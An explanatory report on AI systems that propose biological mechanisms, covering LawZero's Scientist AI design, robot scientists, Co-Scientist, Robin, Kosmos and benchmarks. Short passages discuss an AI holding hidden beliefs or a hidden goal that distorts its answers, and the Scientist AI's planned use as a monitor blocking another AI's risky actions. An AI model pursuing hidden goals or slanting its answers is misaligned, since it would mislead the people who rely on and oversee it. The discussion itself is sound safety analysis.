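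Feedback is harder to represent. The Explainer can propose only acyclic graphs, in which no path of arrows leads from a statement back to itself. Goodwin's loop, in which a repressor blocks its own gene, would need separate statements for different times, such as "the repressor is high at noon" and "the gene is off at one o'clock". Following three molecules every hour for a day would take at least 72 statements. The rules connecting them could be the same each hour, but a reader would probably find the original three-part loop easier to understand.

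The arrows can also mislead when two statements are related in some way other than cause and effect. The researchers give the example of an object's mass in kilograms and in pounds. Either could appear as the cause of the other, and no data would show which arrow was right. Biology has a similar problem with parts and wholes. In the cyanobacterial clock, an arrow from the KaiC molecules to the rhythm would wrongly present a whole as a later effect of its parts.

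### Whether short theories are legible

Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI's preference for short, predictive theories to produce explanations like those of human science, which are often concise causal mechanisms. Scientists do value simplicity, but a short theory does not always describe a mechanism, and it can be hard to understand.

Sometimes the shortest theory is an equation. If the data showed only how much oxygen haemoglobin holds at different pressures, Hill's formula would be preferable to Perutz's mechanism, because it fits the curve with two constants. The extra length of Perutz's mechanism is justified only when the data include results that the formula can't predict, such as the effect of removing a salt bridge. A Scientist AI's choice between a mechanism and an equation would therefore depend partly on whether its data included interventions on the parts.

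A true biological theory may also be long. Each result like the deletion of B, which is 90 times as likely under the theory with B as under the one without it, offsets about 6.5 bits of extra length, since log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5. The 5 bits in the example are only enough to pick one item from a list of 32, and describing a real protein and its activity would take more. If describing B took 30 bits, the theory with B would need five such results to become the more probable one. Researchers have enough data on well-studied systems to support long theories, but for a newly discovered phenomenon the AI might leave out real parts of the mechanism.

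Parts of a mechanism that can replace each other are especially easy for the AI to leave out. Deleting only one of them changes nothing, and a shorter theory without either part predicts that result just as well. The AI would have little reason to include them until someone deleted both.

A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short word for "repressor", adding a repressor to a theory might take 5 bits. If the theory had to define a repressor, it might take 15, and B would need three results instead of one. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question and left it open. The 2026 version allows natural language, mathematics and computer code. Using biologists' own vocabulary would make the explanations easier to read, but it would also favour familiar ideas. For example, a language built around genes that repress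 themselves would have made the three-protein clock in cyanobacteria look less likely.

Even a short theory in familiar terms can be hard to use. An explanation is legible only if a competent reader can both follow it and use it to make predictions. The rules of Go are easy to learn, but nobody can work out the best move from them alone. Goodwin's model has only three equations, yet Goodwin himself was wrong about when it would oscillate.

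Some steps may not be readable. Where people have found no good theory and can only fit the data with machine learning, Bengio and colleagues expect the AI to break the problem into a graph of simpler steps, some containing complex numerical formulas. A step could also consist of the settings for a small machine-learning model, though they call this a last resort because the settings would take so many bits to describe. The graph would still be more informative than one large neural network, because a reader could see which causes affect which step. But the reader would learn only the inputs and outputs of the opaque step.

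### Whether the stated reasons support the answer

A readable explanation is of little use if the AI's answer doesn't depend on it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that predictions must pass through a causal model that people can inspect. But the 2026 design also allows the Predictor to answer without using the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues had already conceded that the AI's intuitive answer will often be more precise than its explanation and will generally remain uninterpretable. They compare this to a physicist who knows how water flows but relies on intuition about it in daily life. Their remedy is to let users question the AI and get gradually more detailed explanations.

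When the Predictor does use the Explainer, the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes an internal check that the stated reasons support the answer. The calculation uses the probabilities of the reasons, as in the *lacI* example, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. If the Predictor's direct answer is 0.3 but the calculation from its stated reasons gives 0.78, the two numbers can't both be right, so training should bring them closer together.

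A user could check a single explanation in a similar way. If the Predictor gave the enzyme a 0.78 chance of appearing whether or not *lacI* encodes a repressor, the statement about the repressor would contribute nothing to the answer.

However, an explanation can pass this check and still be wrong. Monod's suggestion that the always-on mutants made their own inducer would have supported the right prediction about them, and it took an experiment to refute it. The Predictor also evaluates both the reasons and the answer, so an error that affects both evaluations could pass the check. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the part of the AI that generates explanations may produce misleading arguments. They argue that this doesn't matter if the part that evaluates those arguments is neutral, so the reliability of the explanations depends largely on the Predictor.

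The researchers behind the 2026 design also concede that the network may hold beliefs that it can't express in words and that could stay hidden. They argue that a hidden goal could do serious harm only by distorting many answers in a coordinated way, which would make the AI's predictions worse and so conflict with its training. This may reassure someone worried about a dangerous AI, but it is less helpful to a biologist who has a correct prediction and wants to know the mechanism behind it.

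Even a statement in plain words might not mean what it appears to mean. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, when asked which part of the plan might prove hard, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the AI's unobserved variables would drift. For example, "the repressor is on the operator" might come to mean "*lacZ* is off", because the two usually go together. A question about a cell with a broken promoter could reveal the mistake, since *lacZ* would be off there whether or not the repressor was on the operator.

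Bengio argues that such drift shouldn't happen. According to the 2026 design, the same words appear in many measurements, claims, paraphrases and translations, so a statement whose meaning had shifted would explain some of them badly. He also suggests testing whether the AI uses its statements the way an ordinary language model does. This test could catch a large shift in meaning, but it might miss one that the ordinary model shared.

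### Learning causes without acting

Some critics doubt that the Scientist AI could learn mechanisms without acting on the world, because correlations alone often can't show what causes what. The 2026 design removes some wrong causal graphs by excluding any in which a cause comes later than its effect. But a barometer falls before a storm, so this rule wouldn't exclude a graph in which the barometer causes the storm.

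The AI would learn from the results of past experiments as well as from passive observations, which makes the objection much weaker than it would be with passive observations alone. It could learn from Jacob and Monod's mutants, for instance, without making any itself. Someone would still have to run experiments on mechanisms that nobody has tested.

Bengio and colleagues propose that the AI suggest experiments for people to carry out. It would favour experiments with the highest expected information gain, which are the ones it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the theories the most. In the example with two theories, a second independent deletion would remove, on average, about two-thirds of the uncertainty left after the first. An experiment for which both theories predicted the same result would remove none. Critics reply that an AI that can't seek out information itself will fall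 behind those that can. They may be right, but their objection concerns the AI's speed more than the quality of its explanations.

### What LawZero has built and tested

By 2025, researchers had trained neural networks to propose causal models, each with a probability roughly proportional to the weight it was given. But Bengio and colleagues noted that this work covered only specific domains, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to write. They said nobody had yet shown how to scale the methods up.

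The 2026 design came with mathematical arguments but no working system. Its claims about accuracy apply as data and computing power grow without limit, and they depend on assumptions about how well the AI will learn what statements mean. The accompanying press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the work a formal case resting on assumptions and says the researchers have proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

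Several of the proposed tests apply to explanations. Researchers could inspect samples from the Explainer and check whether the Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". They could also reword or translate a statement to see whether its probability stays the same, and check how the Predictor handles statements that contradict each other. These tests could show whether the AI uses language consistently, but not whether it has found the right mechanism.

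LawZero's *Research* describes one experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This is some evidence that a language model can report on its own internal state, but the experiment didn't test a Predictor or an Explainer.

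Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Scientist AI will first be used to estimate whether another AI's actions could cause harm and to block those that are too risky. LawZero also expects it to generate hypotheses in medicine and other fields. Blocking harmful actions requires reliable probabilities more than detailed mechanisms, so even a successful first product might reveal little about how well the Explainer can explain biology.

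## How well AI systems propose biological mechanisms

Nobody can yet test the Scientist AI's explanations, because LawZero hasn't finished building it. But other AI systems have been proposing and testing biological hypotheses since the 2000s. Their successes are easy to overrate, because the supporting experiments often test only part of the proposed mechanism.

### Adam's hypotheses about yeast genes

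The first of these systems was Adam, a laboratory robot that Ross King's group built to study yeast. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. According to *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, an early version learned which genes yeast uses to make certain amino acids. It did significantly better when it chose informative experiments than when it chose experiments at random.

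In a project published in 2009, Adam looked for the genes behind 13 "orphan" enzymes, which biologists thought yeast had but couldn't match to genes. Adam had a model of yeast metabolism, written as logical statements about roughly 1,200 genes and 800 small molecules. It used databases to find candidate genes, then predicted what should happen if each candidate was right. For example, if a gene encodes an enzyme that yeast needs to make the amino acid lysine, a mutant without that gene should make less lysine. Adding a compound from later in the pathway should then help the mutant more than it helps normal yeast. Adam's robots measured how fast both kinds of yeast grew with and without such compounds.

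Adam tested 20 hypotheses. Twelve were new and passed the statistical test. Six others already had strong support in published work missing from Adam's database. Of the last two, one failed the test and the other may be a mistake, because the gene's known function could explain the growth result.

A change in growth is only indirect evidence that a gene encodes a particular enzyme. King's group therefore purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to one step in making lysine, and all three carried out the reaction. The group didn't do this for the other hypotheses. They suggested that biologists had overlooked such genes partly because several genes can do the same job.

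Adam's hypotheses were narrow, each filling one gap in a mechanism that biologists already knew, much like naming the enzyme in one of Reactome's "unknown" black boxes. But because they were written in logic, anyone could see exactly what they claimed and derive their consequences.

Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024), in *Genesis*, extend this approach to the whole of yeast metabolism. A typical rule is that a reaction runs if all its starting substances and at least one enzyme that can carry it out are present. Such a rule can represent redundancy among enzymes, which a plain causal graph can't. Their software proposed 2,094 changes that might improve the model. They also warn that simplicity is an unreliable guide in biology, because organisms are products of long evolution. If so, the Scientist AI's preference for short theories could mislead it.

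### Nine predictions about yeast under stress

King and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology have since added language models. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on Eve, Adam's successor. It started with about 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which mutants are sensitive to which chemicals. One program searched these facts for logical patterns, and another linked the patterns to amino acid levels in thousands of mutants. For example, mutants sensitive to lithium tended to contain less arginine, which suggested that adding arginine would protect yeast from lithium. The system produced 1,933 such hypotheses.

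GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then designed experiments and turned them into instructions for the robots. People prepared solutions, moved some of the plates and checked the plans for safety.

In each experiment, the robots grew yeast with a stress such as caffeine, with an added nutrient, with both, and with neither, to test whether the nutrient changed the yeast's resistance to the stress. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and 1 millimole of arginine per litre cut it by 2.5%. If the two acted independently, yeast given both would grow 0.466 × 0.975 ≈ 45% as much as untreated yeast. The researchers estimated that the combination cut growth by a further 19%, which implies about 37%.

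They also measured whether the nutrient built up inside the cells, and used a different amino acid as a control. The table shows all nine predictions:

| Added nutrient | Stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Did the nutrient build up in the cells? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Not clearly |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher, but the control also raised it | Not clearly |
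| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower, but the control also lowered it | Not clearly |
| Lysine | High sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change | Yes |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | Yes |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | No, its level fell |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change | Not clearly |

The system made the aminoadipate prediction by analysing the results for glutamate and formic acid, which shows that it could learn from a failed prediction. For the last prediction, it reused data from an earlier experiment.

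Three of the nine predictions about resistance were right. Six experiments showed a clear effect, and three of those effects were in the predicted direction, the same as guessing would average. Six results are too few to judge the method, and some of the failures were informative. For example, lysine strongly protected yeast from high sugar, although the system had predicted the opposite.

In each hypothesis, adding a nutrient raises its level inside the cell, and the higher level changes resistance. Only the experiment with arginine and caffeine supported both steps. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine without clearly building up in the cells, so the researchers suspect that something the cells make from it is responsible.

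Even the arginine result still needs a mechanistic explanation. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that it involves TORC1, a group of proteins that controls growth, because caffeine inhibits TORC1 and arginine also affects it. They didn't test this. One test would be to see whether the effect disappears in yeast with caffeine-resistant TORC1. GPT-4o had also suggested mechanisms, but the researchers made little use of them.

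The university announced the study under the title *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). The discoveries are interactions between pairs of substances, and the study does not identify their mechanisms.

### Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos

Other systems use language models to search the literature and propose hypotheses in ordinary language. In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two of them, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. In Co-Scientist, several agents based on Google's Gemini models propose, debate and rank hypotheses, then refine the best. Individual researchers are being given access to it through a tool called Hypothesis Generation (Google DeepMind, 2026). Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia (2026). People did the laboratory work for both systems.

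| System and topic | Proposed mechanism | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist: acute myeloid leukaemia | Leukaemia cells depend on IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress | Whether KIRA6, a compound that blocks IRE1α, slows these cells in a dish |
| Co-Scientist: liver fibrosis | Certain proteins that control how cells package their DNA promote scarring | Whether drugs that block such proteins reduce scarring in small lumps of liver tissue grown in the laboratory |
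| Co-Scientist: bacterial DNA | Pieces of DNA reach new species by using the tails of different viruses | The proposed mechanism itself |
| Robin: dry macular degeneration, a cause of blindness | The drug ripasudil helps cells in the retina clear away debris, possibly through a pump called ABCA1 | Whether ripasudil increases the clearing of debris and the amount of ABCA1's messenger RNA |

The leukaemia result has the same weakness as the early evidence on MELK. KIRA6 slowed the cells, but in 2019 Mohamed Mahameed and colleagues had reported that it also strongly inhibits KIT, a kinase that some leukaemia cells rely on. KIRA6 could therefore be useful even if the IRE1α explanation is wrong. Removing IRE1α from the cells and then adding KIRA6 would help show which protein matters.

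Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) explains that Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford is using Co-Scientist to look for medicines that could slow or reverse liver scarring. For that purpose, whether a drug works may matter more than whether the proposed mechanism is complete.

The bacterial case is the best test of whether an AI system can propose a mechanism. Some bacteria carry pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, that build their own protein shells but need a tail from a virus to enter another cell. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how almost identical cf-PICIs had reached different species. They had already found by experiment that the shells can attach to tails from different viruses, but they hadn't published this. Co-Scientist proposed the same answer and ranked it first among its hypotheses.

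Co-Scientist didn't have the experimental result, so this comes close to a test on a held-out intervention. However, Penadés's group had shown in a 2023 paper that cf-PICIs take tails from viruses. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species, but that is a much smaller step than working out the whole mechanism.

Robin went further than the others in looking for a mechanism. Nature Asia reports that after ripasudil increased the clearing of debris, Robin suggested follow-up studies that identified possible new drug targets. In one, researchers measured gene activity in treated cells, and Robin's analysis pointed to ABCA1, which pumps fats out of cells. But a rise in ABCA1's messenger RNA could be a side effect of the drug. To find out whether the pump helps to clear debris, researchers would have to disable it and see whether ripasudil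 still increases clearing. They would also need to show that clearing more debris slows the disease.

Clinical Laboratory International reports that the computational biologist Olivier Elemento, commenting on both papers, noted that the hypotheses that passed their tests mostly recombine published facts. Such hypotheses can still be useful, because nobody can read all the relevant papers, but they are weak evidence that these systems can find a mechanism with unfamiliar parts.

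Kosmos, a later system from FutureHouse and its spin-off Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research question and works for up to 12 hours. It alternates between analysing the data and reading papers, then writes a report. In 2025 Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues published an evaluation in which scientists checked 102 statements from such reports:

| Type of statement | Share judged accurate |
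|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

A proposed mechanism usually depends on statements of the least accurate type. If it depended on three such statements and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 19% of the time.

In one project, Kosmos found that certain neurons in ageing mice make less of the proteins that keep an "eat me" signal off the cell's surface. It proposed that immune cells then engulf these neurons, which might help explain why such neurons are vulnerable in Alzheimer's disease. Gene activity data supported the first step, but showing that immune cells remove neurons for this reason would require an experiment.

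### A CRISPR-like system with no known function

AI systems can also find possible parts of a mechanism before anyone knows what the parts do. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had found a CRISPR-like system. Scientists dispute the discovery. The system's resemblance to CRISPR suggests what it might do, but its function is still unknown, so there is no phenomenon for a mechanism to explain.

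It can take decades to get from an observation to a tested mechanism, as it did with CRISPR. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues described its unusual repeated DNA in *E. coli* in 1987. Rodolphe Barrangou and colleagues first showed by experiment in 2007 that such repeats, with pieces of viral DNA between them, help bacteria resist viruses.

### Four benchmarks and what they test

Individual discoveries are a poor guide to how often AI systems are right, since researchers are more likely to publish successes. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every system the same tasks and counting the failures too. Four recent ones, MechHypoBench, SciGym, BIOME-Bench and MechReasoner, test different abilities:

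| Benchmark | What the AI receives | What it has to produce | Main ability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MechHypoBench | Data with disguised names | A mechanism that explains the data | Inference from data |
| SciGym | A simulated biological system to experiment on, with disguised names | The system's missing reactions | Choosing experiments and inferring from the results |
| BIOME-Bench | A pathway and the real names of molecules in it | How the molecules affect one another | Recall of the literature |
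| MechReasoner | A full description of a physical device | What the device can or must do | Deduction from a known mechanism |

A system could do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone studying a new phenomenon most needs a system that can infer mechanisms from data, because the literature doesn't yet contain the answer.

### Inferring a mechanism from data

Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, introduced MechHypoBench. It contains 300 tasks, 120 easy and 180 hard, based on 244 papers from 14 scientific fields, so it isn't limited to biology. The researchers built each task in four steps:

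1. They took a mechanism from a published paper and turned it into a graph with numerical functions and parameters.
2. They paired it with an unrelated real dataset. Its variables stood for the factor under study, the surrounding conditions, earlier exposure and the stage of the process.
3. They used the mechanism to calculate an outcome for each set of conditions in the dataset, added noise and disguised the names.
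4. They gave the AI agent some of the results and kept the rest hidden.

Each task therefore uses real conditions but simulated outcomes, so it has a known right answer. The disguised names make it hard to succeed by remembering the original paper.

The agent studies the data and writes an explanation in any form. A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads only this explanation. For each pair of hidden conditions that differ in one respect, it estimates how likely the outcome is to rise, fall or stay the same from one to the other. The score is the share of pairs for which the answer it rates most likely is correct. Explanations worded differently can get the same score if they imply the same changes.

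In the hard tasks, overall trends are misleading. For example, a drug might raise the level of an enzyme in fresh cells but lower it in cells that have been exposed to the drug before. If most of the data come from fresh cells, the overall trend is upwards, and an agent that relies on it will be wrong about the other cells. Xie and colleagues classed a task as hard if a simple method based on overall trends got at least six of ten comparisons wrong.

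They also gave the interpreting model the true mechanism, once in words and once with its equations and parameters. The table compares these with the best general agent, which was GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex software with written guidance on scientific methods:

| Explanation given to the interpreting model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations and parameters | 96.8% | 97.5% |
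| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent's hypothesis | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mismatched description of a mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The true mechanism scored about 9 points lower on easy tasks and 15 points lower on hard ones when it was described in words without equations. The best agent scored a further 23 and 32 points below that description. So the agent lost more points by failing to find the mechanism than a perfect explanation would lose by leaving out the equations.

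The comparison also favours equations, because the researchers made every mechanism numerical before generating the data. A verbal description leaves out numbers that can determine even whether a quantity rises or falls. For example, casein kinases both protect PER2 and mark it for destruction, so their net effect depends on the numbers. Real mechanisms depend on numbers too, but biologists often don't know them. A language model interpreted every explanation, so some errors may have occurred because the model failed to work out what a correct description implies.

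The agent's hypotheses could mislead the interpreting model. On hard tasks, the model gave the correct direction a probability of about 27% when it used the best agent's hypotheses, based on the geometric mean implied by the benchmark's second score. Treating the three directions as equally likely would have given 33%. When the model was given the true mechanism in words, the figure was 58%. Missing or invalid answers lowered the agents' scores, because Xie and colleagues scored them as if the agent had proposed nothing.

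Part of the difficulty was finding the important patterns. On 40 tasks, two agents each scored 10 points higher when given summaries of how the outcome varied with conditions, even though the summaries contained no new data. Asking the agents to keep organized notes on their own findings raised scores by only about 2 points, since notes can't include a pattern the agent has missed.

Software designed for scientific discovery didn't help either. AI-Scientist-v2, which also used GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.2% on easy tasks and 43.8% on hard ones, below the general agent. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores may understate what AI can do now.

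### Choosing experiments on simulated cells

The agent can't collect more data in MechHypoBench, but it can run simulated experiments in SciGym, which Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*. The researchers took 350 published models of biological systems, removed the reactions and replaced the names of the molecules with codes. An agent can change the starting amount of a molecule, see how the amounts of all the molecules change over time, and write code to analyse the results. It has up to 20 rounds before it must submit a set of reactions.

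Duan and colleagues tested six models, released between October 2024 and April 2025, on the 137 smallest systems, each with fewer than ten reactions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Of the reactions it proposed, 38% had the right inputs and products, and it found 32% of the real reactions. These figures fell to 21% and 17% when it also had to identify the modifiers, which are molecules that affect a reaction without being used up.

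Modifiers were hard for all six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 35% of the links between a reaction's inputs and its products but only 3% of the links between inputs and modifiers. Suppose the modifier is an enzyme that turns A into B. A falls as B rises, so the link between them is easy to see. But the total amount of enzyme doesn't change. To discover the enzyme's role, the agent has to change its amount and check whether the reaction speeds up or slows down.

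Overlooking modifiers is a serious weakness in biology, because much of the control in cells depends on these molecules, which affect a process without being used up. For example, MEK1 adds a phosphate to ERK2, and the *lac* repressor blocks a gene. An agent that misses modifiers may list what a cell makes but leave out the feedback that controls it.

All six models did better with experiments than without, so they learned something from the results. But their errors grew with the number of reactions. Their proposed systems were also less accurate when the researchers changed the starting amounts, which suggests that the models had partly fitted the experiments they had seen instead of finding the mechanism.

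SciGym is easier than a laboratory in some ways, since its measurements have no noise and include every molecule. But the permitted experiments can't always distinguish the right system from every alternative, so even a perfect agent might not score 100%. The AI models tested are also old, so the results are better evidence of which parts of a mechanism are hard to find than of what current systems can do.

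### Recalling mechanisms from the literature

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *BIOME-Bench* from the abstracts of papers on 240 pathways in humans, mice and rats. The benchmark gives a model real names and no raw data, so it mainly tests what the model has learned from biology papers and how well it can connect those facts.

In one task, the model has to choose the relation between two molecules, such as "activates" or "inhibits", from a fixed list. The ten models tested got between 42% and 55% of the 11,578 questions right. They often confused direct regulation with a more distant effect, for example by choosing "activates" when the answer was "leads to". When the answer was the vaguer "regulates", they often chose a more specific relation. A mechanism built from such answers could connect the right molecules but be wrong about how they affect each other.

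In each of the other task's 1,347 questions, the model receives a pathway and a list of altered molecules and writes a mechanism that connects them. A language model compared each answer with a description taken from the paper's abstract and usually scored it above 4 out of 5 for factual accuracy. But the answers included only 37% to 45% of the relations in the reference description, so they were mostly plausible but incomplete, at least compared with one paper.

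The judging model's scores need some caution, because a description can score 3 out of 5 and still contain serious errors in the mechanism. When Wei and colleagues replaced important molecules or relations in correct descriptions with wrong ones, the model's scores fell, but the altered descriptions still averaged 3.17 out of 5 for causal reasoning.

The reference answers can also be doubtful. According to one about osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, the kinase SGK1 adds a phosphate to a tyrosine in the protein STAT3, raising the level of another protein, MYCL, which switches on a gene for breaking down bone. But SGK1 belongs to a family of kinases that add phosphates to serine and threonine, so it probably affects this tyrosine through another kinase. A model that pointed this out might lose marks for disagreeing with the reference. Two experts checked 50 of the benchmark's examples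 and approved all of them, but they were asked to confirm that the examples matched the abstracts.

### Working out what a mechanism implies

A correct mechanism is of limited use to an AI that can't deduce its consequences. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) tested this ability with 1,120 questions about 18 electrical, thermal and mechanical systems. The benchmark includes no biology, but it isolates deduction well because each question includes the system's parts, their connections and the rules they follow.

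The quantities in these systems have no exact values. A temperature may be described only as rising, or a current only as zero, so several behaviours can fit the description. One example is enough to prove that a sequence of events is possible, but proving that one state must always lead to another requires ruling out every exception.

GPT-5.5, the strongest of nine models tested, answered 60.9% of the questions completely correctly. OpenAI's older o3 came second with 32.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 76.1% on the simplest group of questions and 38.0% on the most complex. It did worst on questions about what must happen, answering 23.1% completely correctly. Each of these questions requires several judgments, and GPT-5.5 got 65.6% of those judgments right. Giving the same answer every time would have got 50% right.

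This weakness matters for biological explanations because people often test a mechanism by asking what must happen if it is true. If an AI wrongly concludes that a mechanism rules out a certain result, a researcher who observes that result could reject a correct explanation.

The questions contained everything needed to answer them, since a conventional program that read the same text and applied the rules step by step answered all 1,120 correctly. Gusicuma and Freitas didn't let the language models use tools, so a model that could write and run such a program might do much better. It would still need a description precise enough for a program to follow, like Adam's logical statements. An ordinary paragraph about a cell usually isn't that precise.

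## Checking a mechanism written by an AI

Somebody has to interpret a mechanism written in words before anyone can test it, while equations and proofs need much less interpretation. A computer can instantly compare Hill's formula with a thousand measurements of haemoglobin. A proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, and people then only have to check that it proves the statement they intended.

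Robin's proposal that ripasudil helps cells in the retina clear debris, possibly through the fat pump ABCA1, is much harder to check. It doesn't specify whether the drug should still work in cells without ABCA1. A researcher who decides that it shouldn't would have to test this by growing the cells, disabling the gene, adding the drug and measuring how much debris the cells take up. If the drug still works, the proposal may be wrong, or another pump may have taken over.

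*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why a method that has worked well in mathematics is hard to copy in biology. Checking a candidate solution in mathematics often takes almost no effort, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. This has improved results on problems that had been open for decades. A biological test is slow and expensive, and often gives only part of the answer. The Chalmers system, for instance, produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, but its robots tested only nine predictions.

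Some mechanisms in biology are also easier to check than others. Reis-Filho and Chang place protein design close to software, because it has fast laboratory tests and five decades of known protein structures to check against. Checking is hardest in whole organisms and patients, where an answer can take years. CAST needed about 1,500 patients to test one idea about premature heartbeats.

### A procedure from cheap to costly

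Researchers can avoid some of this expense by starting with checks that need no laboratory. The table lists six steps, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the phenomenon and the wording | Claims so vague that any result would fit them | Precise claims that are false |
| Trace each step to its evidence | Invented sources and unsupported steps | Published results that are wrong |
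| Turn the text into a form a computer can run | Missing steps and missing numbers | Different mechanisms that would behave the same way |
| Ask someone who has only the text to predict results | Knowledge the author used but left out | Mistakes that the reader also makes |
| Compare it with rivals and scrambled versions | Explanations that convince people only because they are fluent | Rivals that nobody has proposed |
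| Run the experiment on which the rivals disagree most | Mechanisms that make wrong predictions | Flaws in the experiment |

The wording of a mechanism should be specific. "Ripasudil helps retinal cells" could describe almost any improvement. A better version is "retinal pigment epithelial cells in a dish take up more debris after treatment with ripasudil, because the drug makes them produce more ABCA1". The statement should name the type of cell because results often depend on it. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that KIRA6, the leukaemia compound that Co-Scientist proposed, was more active against one line of leukaemia cells than against two others.

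The researcher should also write down in advance which results would count against the mechanism. Otherwise it is easy to reread "through ABCA1" as "partly through ABCA1" after a disappointing experiment. For a similar reason, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and plans before seeing the results.

**Tracing the evidence.** Robin's proposal contains at least four claims, and the evidence for them differs:

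1. Ripasudil blocks ROCK enzymes. This is the drug's known action.
2. Blocking ROCK makes cells produce more ABCA1 messenger RNA. RNA sequencing found this with ripasudil and with another ROCK blocker.
3. The extra messenger RNA leads to more working pumps. RNA sequencing can't show this, because it doesn't measure protein.
4. More pumps lead to more clearing of debris. Thakur describes the ABCA1 result as a further clue, not proof of how the treatment works.

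The most important claim therefore has the weakest evidence. A real citation may support a weaker claim than the one the AI made, so the checker should open the source for each claim and find out which cells the researchers used and whether they intervened or only observed.

**Making it computable.** Writing the mechanism as a Boolean network is often enough to expose an ambiguity. The proposal could mean that clearing increases only if ABCA1 does, or that it increases if either ABCA1 or some other effect of the drug is present. Whoever writes the rule has to choose, and the two rules make different predictions about cells without ABCA1. If the mechanism contains a loop, running the model may also show that the described parts don't produce the phenomenon, as happened with the p53 diagram. An AI that translates the mechanism into a model may fill gaps without mentioning it, so the checker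 should ask for a list of everything it added.

**Predicting from the text alone.** A reader who uses only the explanation to answer a new version of the problem can find mistakes that checking the original answer would miss. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated that getting at least one six from six dice is more likely than getting at least two sixes from twelve dice or at least three from eighteen. But Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, note that his verbal explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

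Xie and colleagues used a separate interpreting model in MechHypoBench because an agent making predictions from its own hypothesis might use analyses that it never wrote down. A laboratory can do the same by giving the text to two colleagues, who independently predict whether each of several interventions will raise, lower or not affect the outcome. If they disagree, the text is probably ambiguous. If they know the field, disguising names such as ABCA1 helps prevent them from relying on what they already know.

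A checker can show readers the AI's mechanism alongside rival mechanisms and scrambled versions, made by replacing ABCA1 with an unrelated protein or reversing one of the steps. If readers find a scrambled version just as convincing, their approval of the original is weak evidence that it is correct.

Scrambled versions also give a baseline for scores. Mismatched descriptions scored nearly 40% in MechHypoBench, so a hypothesis that scores no higher may contain nothing useful. Mismatched descriptions also made the interpreting model more confident in its mistakes. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct direction was about 5%, compared with about 14% when it had no description. A geometric mean falls sharply when a model is confidently wrong.

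A rival explanation has to be a serious alternative. ROCK enzymes help control a cell's internal structure and other processes involved in taking up debris. Blocking them might therefore increase debris clearing directly, with the rise in ABCA1 only a side effect. Or the drug might work by both routes, with either one enough on its own.

**Choosing the experiment.** The three explanations make these predictions about whether clearing will increase:

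| Experiment | ABCA1 is the only route | ABCA1 is a side effect | Either route is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add ripasudil again | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disable ABCA1, then add ripasudil | No | Yes | Yes |
| Increase ABCA1 without the drug | Yes | No | Yes |

Repeating the original experiment would show whether the effect is reliable, but it wouldn't help choose among the explanations. The second experiment can single out the first explanation, and the third experiment can single out the second explanation. Doing both would distinguish all three explanations, provided the interventions affect only ABCA1.

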